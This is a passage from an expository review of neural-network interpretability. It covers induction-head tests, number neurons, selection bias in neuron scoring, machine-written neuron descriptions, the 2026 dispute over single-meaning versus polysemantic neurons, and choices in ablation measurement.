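*Curve Circuits* (2021) reconstructed the curve-detection algorithm from the network's weights and built artificial curve neurons by hand. The artificial neurons' responses approximated those of the original neurons over a range of radii and orientations. This test is demanding because the researchers had to understand the mechanism well enough to reproduce the tuning.

### The repeated-token test for induction heads

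Researchers can also use controlled inputs to classify attention heads. An induction head continues a sequence that has already appeared. If token B followed token A earlier and A appears again, the head attends to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to predict B next. The induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token into the next position.

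Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by two behaviours on repeated random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and it raises the model's score for the attended token (copying). To measure prefix matching, they drew 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, and repeated the sequence four times. The prefix-matching score is the head's average attention to the correct earlier tokens across ten such inputs.

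If the sequence "violin seven moss" appears twice, an ideal induction head at the second "seven" puts all its attention on the first "moss". A head that spread its attention evenly over the full four-repeat input would put only about 3% on the correct tokens.

The tokens are random to rule out another explanation for the head's behavior. Olsson and colleagues explain that a simpler head might attend to any earlier token that could plausibly come next, whether or not it had followed the current token before. In a sentence about a cat sitting on a mat, this strategy and matching repeated text could both lead to "mat". In a random sequence, no continuation is more plausible than another, so only the repetition can guide the head. In small attention-only models, the prefix-matching scores also agreed well with a measure calculated from the weights.

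The test is still in use, with some changes. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) used 50 random tokens, again repeated four times, and found that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or higher, with some reaching 0.98. That paper and *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) both dropped the copying score, and the 2025 paper cites evidence that nearly all heads have some ability to copy. A head can therefore qualify on its attention pattern alone, although the original definition also covered its output.

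Random tokens can also hide behaviour that depends on meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) described concept-level induction heads, which attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy whole words. These heads are responsible for tasks such as translating single words, while token-level heads are vital for copying nonsense. A random sequence contains few meaningful multi-token words, so the standard test would probably miss many concept-level heads.

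### Number neurons

An earlier dispute about whether image classifiers contain number neurons centred on the dot pictures. Nasr and colleagues had reported such neurons in a network trained only to recognise objects. According to Zhang and Wu, the experiment used 16 numbers from 1 to 30 and three sets of pictures. One set varied the size and spacing of the dots at random, another held their total area and density constant, and the third used various shapes but held the area of their overall outline constant. A unit counted as number-selective if its response differed significantly between numbers and showed no significant effect of picture set or of its interaction with number. With seven pictures per number in each set, 9.6% of the 37,632 units met this criterion, and their tuning curves resembled those of monkey neurons.

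Zhang and Wu repeated the analysis with more pictures. The share of number-selective units fell to about 2% with 20 pictures per combination and to zero with 80. When they used the original seven pictures on an untrained network with random weights, 12.8% of units were number-selective, more than in the trained network. They concluded that the number neurons were an artefact of a small sample.

The untrained network shows that units can pass this test without having learned anything. The fall to zero is harder to interpret because a unit passes only if the picture set has no significant effect on it, and with enough pictures even a tiny effect becomes significant. So a unit that responds strongly to number could fail because it is also slightly sensitive to dot size. But when Zhang and Wu trained another network to count the dots, about 60% of its units passed even with 100 pictures per combination.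 The object classifier's units therefore probably depended at least slightly on properties other than number, but the test does not measure how strongly they responded to number.

Researchers can change the number in a language model's prompt and keep every other word the same. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, gave 17 models the prompt "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40 and recorded the activations of their MLP neurons. The models came from five developers and ranged from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. In every model, the neuron that best tracked n also tracked it on held-out numbers, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.98.

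Number neurons looked either monotonic (steadily rising or falling) or bell-shaped, like those in monkeys, depending on how Wu and colleagues selected them. Ranking neurons by their linear correlation with n produced only monotonic ones, because the correlation is high only when the response is close to a straight line. For a neuron with a correlation of 0.95, a straight line explains 0.95², or 90%, of the variation in activation. If a neuron's activation instead peaks midway between 1 and 40 and falls equally on both sides, its correlation with n is zero.

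Wu and colleagues then ranked neurons by how well a quadratic curve, a = β₀ + β₁n + β₂n², predicted held-out activations, and examined the top 30 in each model. They counted a neuron as bell-shaped if the curve explained at least 15 percentage points more of the variation than a straight line and peaked between 5 and 36. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, 13–43% of the top 30 neurons were bell-shaped, compared with 0–10% in the Qwen models and 23% and 0% in the two Gemma models. When they searched beyond the top 30, they found hundreds or thousands of bell-shaped neurons in every model.

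The quadratic criterion also favours some shapes, although Wu and colleagues call it "shape-agnostic". A quadratic curve fits a broad hump much better than a narrow spike, so a neuron active only on 18 and 19 would rank low. The percentages also depend on the cut-offs, but the finding that the linear ranking missed a common kind of neuron is secure.

There is a theoretical reason to expect monotonic codes. Suppose a model represents each number by a single value φ(n) between 0 and 1, reads this value with constant noise, and learns to distinguish numbers in proportion to their frequency p(n). Wu and colleagues show that the best φ has a slope proportional to p(n), so it separates common numbers most widely. If frequency falls as 1/n, φ(n) grows as log n, which is monotonic. But this argument applies to a single value for the whole model, which many neurons could produce together, including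 some with bell-shaped responses.

A neuron tuned to 17 might be responding to the quantity or only to the digits. To test this, Wu and colleagues also recorded the neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves on spelled-out numbers, then correlated each neuron's two curves. The average correlation was between 0.59 and 0.70 for the Llama, Phi and Mistral models. Randomly chosen neurons had correlations of 0.30–0.51, so much of this agreement was not specific to number neurons. The difference was large in Phi but modest in Ministral-8B. In the Qwen models, the average correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.64, and most were below 0.55. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B peaked near 18 in both formats, with almost identical curves (r = 0.96), but it was a hand-picked example. These results support a partial response to quantity in some model families. Wu and colleagues suggest that inputs without number symbols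 would separate quantity from notation more clearly.

### Selecting and scoring on different data

Choosing neurons by their scores exaggerates how selective they are, even when the formula is sound and the inputs are well matched. Wu and colleagues measured the most concept-selective neurons in what they describe as a representative model, using a statistic called d′. This is usually the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation within the groups, though the paper does not give its formula or name the model. The d′ was about 6 on the data used to select the neurons but about 2 on held-out data, where several concepts scored below the level that made-up concepts reached.

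A neuron's measured score combines its true selectivity with an error that depends on which inputs were in the sample. The neuron that scores highest out of many thousands therefore probably has a large error in its favour. When it is measured again on new inputs, the new error is zero on average, so the score tends to fall towards its true value.

Suppose a model has 100,000 neurons, none of them selective, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest measured score would be around 4.4 by chance alone, and the same neuron's expected score on new inputs would be zero. If the neurons do differ in selectivity, the fall is only partial. Let the true scores have variance T and the errors variance E, with both following bell curves centred on zero. A neuron with measured score x then has an expected true score of

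x · T / (T + E).

A fall from 6 to 2 would mean that T / (T + E) is one third, so the errors had twice the variance of the true scores. Real scores may not follow this simple model, but it shows how selective neurons can still lose most of their apparent selectivity.

Neuroscientists call this problem double dipping, which means using the same data to select something and then to measure it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues warned in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) that it distorts results and can invalidate them. A simulation on the website of MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows that the distortion can also affect comparisons other than the one used for selection. The simulation had four conditions, A to D, with no true difference between A and B. Selecting a brain region by its response to A minus its response to D made A and B look significantly different,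 because the selection favoured places where noise had raised the response to A. Selecting the region with independent data removed the false difference.

Sorting neurons into groups can cause the same error, even if no one picks out the best ones. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes an experiment in which a population of neurons shows no overall change after a manipulation. The researchers then group the neurons by their activity before the manipulation, and activity appears to have increased in those that started low. Some of them started low only because of noise, so their activity would probably have risen without the manipulation.

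The class selectivity index has a small bias of this kind because the same data are used to choose the class with the highest mean and to estimate that mean. Suppose a unit has a true mean of 1 for each of ten classes, and each measured mean has a typical error of 0.1. The highest measured mean would be about 1.15 and the index about 0.08, although the true index is zero. Using test images does not remove this bias, because even though they are new to the network, they are still used both to choose the preferred class and to measure the response to it. Choosing the class on half of the images and calculating the index on the other half removes the bias.

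In the number experiment, Wu and colleagues put every number in the same short sentence. They fitted the quadratic curves to either the odd or the even numbers and tested them on the others. With this split, a good held-out score shows that a neuron's tuning is consistent between neighbouring numbers, but the neuron might respond differently to the same numbers in a recipe or a date.

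## Machine-written descriptions and the dispute over single-meaning neurons

Reading examples by hand works for a few dozen neurons, but a language model has hundreds of thousands. Researchers have therefore used other language models to write the descriptions. The first large test, in 2023, produced good descriptions for very few neurons, which was one reason the field turned from neurons to learned features. Since October 2026, researchers have disputed whether this change was a mistake.

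### Explain, simulate and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the usual procedure in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). They gave GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron, with the activation written next to each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. A model given only this description and some text then predicted the neuron's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

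Here is an invented case, with two candidate descriptions of one neuron:

| | The | storm | hit | Kansas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted from "words about weather" | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted from "storms and the places they hit" | 0 | 9 | 1 | 5 |

The first description scores 0.69 and the second 0.97. A perfect prediction would score 1, and a prediction unrelated to the real activations would score about 0.

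Bills and colleagues scored machine-written descriptions of all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. Only 1.7% of the neurons scored above 0.7 when the test mixed strongly activating passages with random ones, and only 0.2% did when it used random passages alone. Even a score of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation in activation unexplained, since 0.7² = 0.49.

A description can score low because the neuron has no simple meaning, because GPT-4 missed the meaning, or because the simulating model applied a good description badly. The score doesn't distinguish between these causes, so 1.7% is not an estimate of how many neurons have a single meaning.

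Better describers raised the scores. In 2024 Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, published descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also described a subset by hand, and the machine descriptions scored slightly higher on average (0.61 against 0.55). The comparison favours the machine, because its procedure uses this kind of score to choose among candidate descriptions, while the people wrote theirs without it. Such catalogues have kept growing. In November 2026 Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing model components, announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, with 1.3 million explanations from its users.

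Simulating every token takes a lot of computation, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced five other ways to score a description. In a common approach, a model uses the description to predict only whether each passage activates the neuron. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) did this for 100 randomly chosen neurons, with ten active and ten silent passages for each, so guessing would score 0.5. Neurons in a model built to have few neurons active at a time scored 0.866. This was 43% higher than in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, which puts the ordinary neurons at about 0.61.

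A description that has to be short can also leave out a neuron's second meaning. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several language-model agents to deal with this. One proposes broad explanations, others break them into parts and group the parts into separate meanings, and another revises the wording after checking it against the neuron's activations.

### Observational and causal errors

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, objected that a description can score well and still be false. They distinguished two claims that a description might imply. The observational claim is that the neuron activates on all inputs that fit the description and on no others. The causal claim is that the network uses the neuron to carry the described concept to its output.

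The correlation score is a weak check on the observational claim. Suppose a neuron responds only to dates in the 1990s and GPT-4 describes it as "dates". The passages that strongly activate the neuron all contain dates, and random passages contain few, so the description scores well. Passages with dates from the 1870s would expose the error, but the procedure is unlikely to include any.

To test the causal claim, Huang and colleagues copied a neuron's activation from one input into the network's run on another. If a neuron carries the year, moving its activation from a text about 1995 to a text about 1870 should change the network's answer to a question about the date. They applied this test and the observational one to OpenAI's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the descriptions that had looked most reliable had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the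 kind described. The causal result is weaker evidence against the descriptions than the observational errors are, because a neuron can carry a concept and still have little effect if other neurons carry it too.

A neuron's description can also omit the neuron's effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct neuron that makes the token "John" more likely, both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about who wrote the Gospel of John. The automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. A researcher who compared only the inputs, which concern password software and scripture, would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

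### Cammarata's rereading of the cat-and-car neuron

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread its main evidence for polysemanticity. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce much of that evidence. He co-wrote the OpenAI study and *Zoom In* (2020), which presented a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 as an example of superposition. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

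The most famous polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that the two have in common. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron fires for foxes' faces and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes push its activation the other way. The responses to pool tables and flames support the V-shape explanation, since a neuron that only combined cats and cars would not be expected to respond to them. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, an aggregator's summary, mentions a revision of 30 October in which Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects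 cats and cars. The V shape may therefore be what these images share without fully describing what the neuron detects.

Cammarata attributes most other apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron begins responding to things similar to those it already detects, and then to things similar to the new ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was small, though the first and last triggers look unrelated to someone who sees only the finished network. Under superposition, by contrast, a network uses one neuron for several things because they rarely occur at the same time, whether or not they are similar.

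Some neurons may also appear to respond to a mixture of unrelated things only because the observer doesn't see what those things have in common. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the essay at length, including its example of a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found words with "pr" in them. The Bengali also fit once he translated it.

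The essay's most direct evidence against superposition comes from changing the size of a network. If networks combine unrelated things in one neuron when they run out of neurons, a smaller network should contain more arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. One neuron in a small network covered many kinds of car, while a large network had separate neurons for specific kinds. The original InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After changes to the architecture that kept its size and training data the same, he judged 99–100% of that layer's neurons easily interpretable, so he attributes the original problem to poor training of the deep layers. He judged legibility himself, and the experiment covered only image classifiers.

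In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main function, often with minor related ones. Roughly another 7% have two related functions, and he does not yet understand 2–4%. He also re-examined GPT-2 XL and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports.

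### What 1.7%, 70% and 90% count

The rise from 1.7% to 90% looks like a fiftyfold improvement, but the percentages answer different questions.

| Figure | Model | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL, all 307,200 neurons | A written description predicts activations token by token with a correlation above 0.7 |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL, 500 sampled neurons | The neuron has one main meaning |
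| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | One pole of the neuron has one main job, possibly with related offshoots |

The first two rows concern the same network, so the difference between them must come from better tools, a different criterion, or both, rather than from newer models. Mowshowitz similarly says that the jump is not a like-for-like comparison.

The 2023 criterion is hard to meet even for a neuron with a single meaning. Suppose such a neuron is active on a tenth of the tokens in the test, always at the same strength. A simulator marks a tenth of the tokens as active, and a fraction p of its marks are right. The correlation is then

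(p − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1).

If half the simulator's marks are right, the neuron scores 0.44 and fails. To pass, about 73% must be right. A simulator that uses only the preceding text would fail on a neuron that activates when a particular word is likely to come next. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the *Titanic* whose "unrelated" activations often occurred just before the word "boat".

Yet some polysemantic neurons also meet the same criterion. If one meaning accounts for 80% of the variation in a neuron's activation and an unrelated, independent meaning accounts for the rest, a description of the first alone could score √0.8, or about 0.89. The score measures how well a description predicts the neuron's activation, which depends only partly on how many meanings the neuron has.

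Counting poles instead of neurons also affects the result. In the 2026 count, the neuron that is positive on the English "it" and negative on Russian nouns and pronouns could count as two clean poles, although a reader could reasonably call it one polysemantic neuron. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, about 81% of neurons have one job at each pole, and those two jobs may still be unrelated.

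Cammarata writes that the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures depends heavily on how weak an activation one includes. Considering only strong activations, he puts it closer to 97%, in small samples. Most of the weaker responses he finds are related to what the neuron mainly responds to. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. Whether Trump and the hats count as a single meaning is a matter of judgement, and Cammarata says no one should treat the percentages as precise.

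### Predicting and replacing neurons in Qwen3.6

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, replaced some of these judgements with measurements. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward blocks for each token. Cammarata is a co-author, and the whole team is at Goodfire.

They first tested whether weak activations matter. On each run of the model, they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in its expert blocks, and its average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This partly justifies describing neurons by their strong activations. But an average can hide larger damage on rare inputs, which is where a neuron's minor meanings would tend to appear.

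To count a neuron's meanings, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it in each context and which later ones use its output, then grouped the contexts by these connections into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. This is a better criterion than whether the triggering texts look similar, because it depends less on the reader's imagination. It also revealed exceptions, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes, and Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

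They then had research agents write descriptions and tested them in several ways. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy alternative, which inflates this number. Suppose the judge is right 95% of the time on both activating and non-activating passages, but only 1 passage in 100 activates the neuron. Of every 10,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only 16% of its positive answers would be right.

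The replacement test is more demanding because a description can pass only if it captures at least part of what the rest of the model uses. Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, substituted activations that a model had simulated from the neuron's description, and measured how much of the damage disappeared. In the neuron's high range, the simulated activations achieved 73% of the maximum recovery possible with any replacement. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This would be difficult if the descriptions covered only accidents of the dataset, like the "Schönhe" fragments that Gurnee and colleagues found.

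Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, studied the problem through neurons' outputs, using a different model family. They estimated what each neuron adds to the model's running vector and found that it contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This count excludes a neuron that adds a concept for cats in one text and an unrelated one for cars in another, although a neuron's fixed output vector makes such a switch hard except by a change of sign. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, as critics had said, but that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact.

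### The case for superposition

The argument from numbers concerns the whole layer rather than any particular neuron. In a layer with n neurons, only n features can each have their own neuron, but there is room for far more than n directions that are nearly at right angles, so a model with many sparse features can gain by using these directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial features of their own design. The networks represented more features than they had dimensions when the features were sparse.

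Superposition also explains why the summed activations of Gurnee and colleagues' three compound-word neurons singled out "social security", which none of the neurons did alone. A hidden common theme in each neuron's list of unrelated phrases would not explain why the lists overlap at such a useful point.

InceptionV1 is not the only image classifier with strange neurons. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) collects examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in the penultimate layer of ResNet50, a later classifier whose shortcut connections make deep layers easier to train. One neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to hedge mazes and toy terriers. A third responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. The clocks and locks could be linked by their round dials, but the birds have no obvious connection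 to either.

In psychophysics experiments, which measure what people perceive, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*) found that people also made better sense of features learned from a whole layer than of single neurons. This is strong evidence against preferring neurons for convenience, since the participants had no stake in the dispute. It is weaker evidence about whether neurons mix meanings arbitrarily, because a neuron can have one meaning that people find hard to see. Even experts who had seen the cat-and-car pictures for years did not notice a V in them.

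Learned features can also fill gaps in what neurons detect. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers. The resulting features included curve detectors at orientations the known neurons didn't cover, and the autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons into parts closer to having a single meaning. Cammarata's explanation of the mess in InceptionV1 concerns its late layers, so it doesn't cover these early-layer neurons.

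Direct comparisons of neurons with learned features in language models conflict. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) calls the question unsettled and cites Ameisen and colleagues, who found that neurons did worse on measures of interpretability than features from a transcoder (a second network that learns to imitate a feed-forward block using few active parts). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. Sparsity and ease of description are different properties, so both results could be right. The lowest score for neurons came from Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in which a rater who did not know which items were neurons and which were learned features gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 and scored the features much higher. That model was very small, with one layer and 512 neurons, and modern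 models may be under less pressure to combine several meanings in one neuron.

Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways they can arise. In the simplest, a network has no more features than neurons but stores the features in directions that don't line up with individual neurons. If feature A has the pattern (0.71, 0.71) across two neurons and feature B has (0.71, −0.71), the patterns are at right angles and don't interfere, yet each neuron responds to both features.

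Two theoretical arguments favour single-meaning neurons. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that in a model of sparse coding where activations are non-negative and use energy, the best solution gives each neuron one underlying variable. Gated language models don't meet the first condition, because their neurons can be strongly negative. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that superposition is needed to compress information into the running vector, which has far fewer coordinates than the model has neurons, but would create too much noise if it also occurred in the neurons. This would explain why Bolukbasi and colleagues found coordinates of BERT's running vector no more meaningful than random directions, and it would be consistent with much of what Tigges and colleagues report about MLP neurons.

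Many researchers still consider the dispute settled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives polysemanticity as the reason for looking beyond neurons. But learned features also have a weakness, since two autoencoders trained on the same activations can divide them up differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes that the data don't determine which features are the right ones. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which takes no side, notes that researchers who stop reading neurons directly lose a reading made without an intermediate trained model, which they could repeat at another stage of training and check by removing the neurons themselves.

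### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote "Finding Neurons in a Haystack", called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

The complaint about definitions is hard to answer because a network doesn't come with a list of elementary concepts. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) illustrates this with a tiny network that classifies points in a plane. One of its neurons is active when x > 0, which looks like a single meaning. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, so that u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2, the same neuron is active when u + v > 0, which mixes two properties. A second network, which looked polysemantic in the original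 axes, looks monosemantic in the new ones. Similarly, anyone counting concepts in text has to choose whether "do it yourself" and "diy" are one concept, based on meaning, or two, based on spelling.

Cammarata accepts part of this. He writes that the number of things in a neuron depends on what one counts as one thing, and that why they share a neuron matters more. The study by Tigges and colleagues, published less than four weeks after the essay, claims that a neuron's strong activations serve a small number of purposes that a short description can capture. This is a weaker claim than the study's title might suggest, and it doesn't require every neuron to mean one thing. The study defines a neuron's roles by its connections, which a critic can check. Nanda could accept the study's claim and still deny that neurons are clean in the sense of the essay's title.

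His other objection, as Hindustan Times reports it, is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. To take a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. A complete dictionary of single neurons would not list the meanings of their combinations, and GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, more than anyone could examine one at a time. The dictionary itself is also incomplete even where it is best, since simulated activations in Qwen3.6 failed to recover 27% of the restorable damage.

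The obvious answer is to trace how neurons drive one another. Cammarata expects this to become easier as more neurons are explained, because each explanation constrains the explanations of neighbouring neurons. This prediction is so far unconfirmed, and it doesn't help decide whether neurons are better than learned features, since both need the same tracing.

### What would separate the views

For the cat-and-car neuron, the way to decide is to stop sorting photographs and make inputs that pull the two explanations apart:

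| Input | If the neuron detects V shapes | If it mixes cats and cars |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed cat's face | High | High |
| Cat's face with a rounded outline | Low | High |
| V drawn on a plain background | High | Low |
| Round clock | Low | Low |

The middle rows are the informative ones. The reported responses to flames and pool tables resemble the third row and favour the V-shape explanation. Intermediate results are also possible, and would mean that the neuron responds more strongly to the shape when it is part of a cat or a car.

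No one can draw up a table like this by hand for every neuron. An audit of thousands, unlike one good example, also risks accepting false themes, because people and language models easily find a theme in unrelated things. The annotators of BERT's sentences found a pattern in 14% of random sets, even though they saw only ten sentences at a time and had nothing to gain from finding one. An agent that has to explain a whole neuron, and can treat an unrelated trigger as a variant of the main theme, may accept far more false patterns.

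Auditors could measure this with fake neurons. They would take a group of strongly activating passages from one neuron, join it to a group from another, and give the result to the same agents without saying so. Suppose the agents judge a fraction f of the fakes to have one main job, and a fraction s of the real neurons. If they recognise every true single-meaning neuron, and real mixtures fool them as often as fakes do, the true share is

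t = (s − f) / (1 − f).

With s = 0.9, a false-acceptance rate (f) of 10% gives t = 0.89, which hardly changes Cammarata's estimate, but a rate of 50% gives t = 0.80 and a rate of 80% gives t = 0.50. His percentage means little until someone measures f. The same agents should also describe learned features and random directions in the same model, using alternatives that nearly fit the description and the whole range of activations.

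Even a fair count would leave open whether the network uses the mixtures as superposition requires. If a feature is spread over several neurons, some later component has to combine their activations to recover it. *Zoom In* showed a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into neurons for dogs, but Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination. He knows of no other published candidate for such a circuit. The three "social security" neurons are a natural place to look for one. Gurnee and colleagues showed that a probe can recover the phrase from the neurons' summed activations, but not that the model does so. If ablating all three damaged the model's continuation of that phrase more than ablating neurons matched for activity, and ablating any one of the three did little, the model would be relying on the group for a feature that none of its members represents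 alone.

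## What removing a component measures

To test whether a model relies on the three "social security" neurons, a researcher would remove them and measure the damage. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), the result would also depend on three choices that studies often leave implicit: the value that replaces the activation, the measure of the output, and the reference inputs that supply the replacement.

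### Measuring the change in output

The ablation effect of a unit is the change in some measure of the model's output when the unit is removed. Many of the results below come from one task, filling in a missing name. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, does this. In a typical sentence, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to fill in "Mary".

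Accuracy here is the share of sentences in which the model finds the right name more probable than the wrong one, which was 99.3% for the intact model. A finer measure is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives each possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The intact model's average was 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John". The third measure, KL divergence, compares the whole distribution:

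KL = Σ p log(p / q),

where p is a token's probability in the intact model, q is its probability after the ablation, and the sum covers every token.

The table shows three invented ablations in a model with only three possible next words.

| | Mary | John | the | Mary above John? | Logit difference | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.38 | Yes | 3.40 | 0 |
| Without head A | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 | Yes | 1.43 | 0.07 |
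| Without head B | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.69 | Yes | 3.40 | 0.20 |
| Without head C | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 | Yes | 4.38 | 0.10 |

Removing any of the three heads leaves accuracy unchanged because "Mary" stays ahead of "John". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) accepts accuracy for confirming a finding but generally recommends continuous measures. Removing head B halves the probability of both names, which leaves the logit difference unchanged. KL divergence does reflect that change, but it is never negative, so it can't show whether a removal helps or harms the model. Removing head C makes the right answer more likely, yet it produces a higher KL divergence than the harmful removal of head A.

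Some studies report the probability of the right answer instead. Changes in probability depend heavily on the starting value, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. In GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the last token of a sentence's subject looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference. Probability can also hide units that work against the right answer, because they can hardly lower the answer's probability if it is already very low.

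KL divergence measures how far removing a component moves a model's predictions from those of the intact model, whether or not the intact model's predictions are correct. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, imagine a model that computes a good answer and then adds noise that neither helps nor hurts on average. Removing the source of the noise would leave the average task score unchanged but produce a positive KL. They still prefer KL for explaining a model's behaviour, partly because it needs less data. For each context, the intact model gives a probability for every possible next word, while a text gives only one next word.

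### Choosing the replacement value

Suppose a unit's activation is 4 on half of the inputs and 6 on the other half, and a later neuron adds this number to its other inputs. The unit's signal is whether it is 1 above or 1 below its average of 5. Replacing the activation shifts the later neuron's input by these amounts:

| Replacement | Shift if the unit was at 4 | Shift if it was at 6 | Mean squared shift |
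|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −4 | −6 | 26 |
| The mean, 5 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| The activation on a random input | 0 or +2 | 0 or −2 | 2 |

Zero ablation changes the later neuron's input by about 5 to remove a signal of only 1. Most of the damage could therefore come from losing the constant 5, which is the same for every input. Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation because later components may depend on a unit's average as if it were a built-in constant, and because zeroing gave noisy results. Mean ablation removes only the variation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) draws the same distinction but uses zero ablation. It treats a large effect as evidence that the model needs the head in some way, without claiming to isolate the head's mechanism.

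Resample ablation, in the last row, replaces the unit's activation with its activation on another randomly chosen input. The unit does produce this value on some input, but half the time in this example it carries the wrong signal. Li and Janson call this spoofing, as opposed to deleting information. They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and one component that tells them apart. Without the component's information, the classifier does best by giving each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If it receives the component's activation from the other input, it becomes certain of the wrong answer, and the loss is infinite.

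To reduce spoofing, they introduced optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average over inputs x of L(M(x, a), M(x)).

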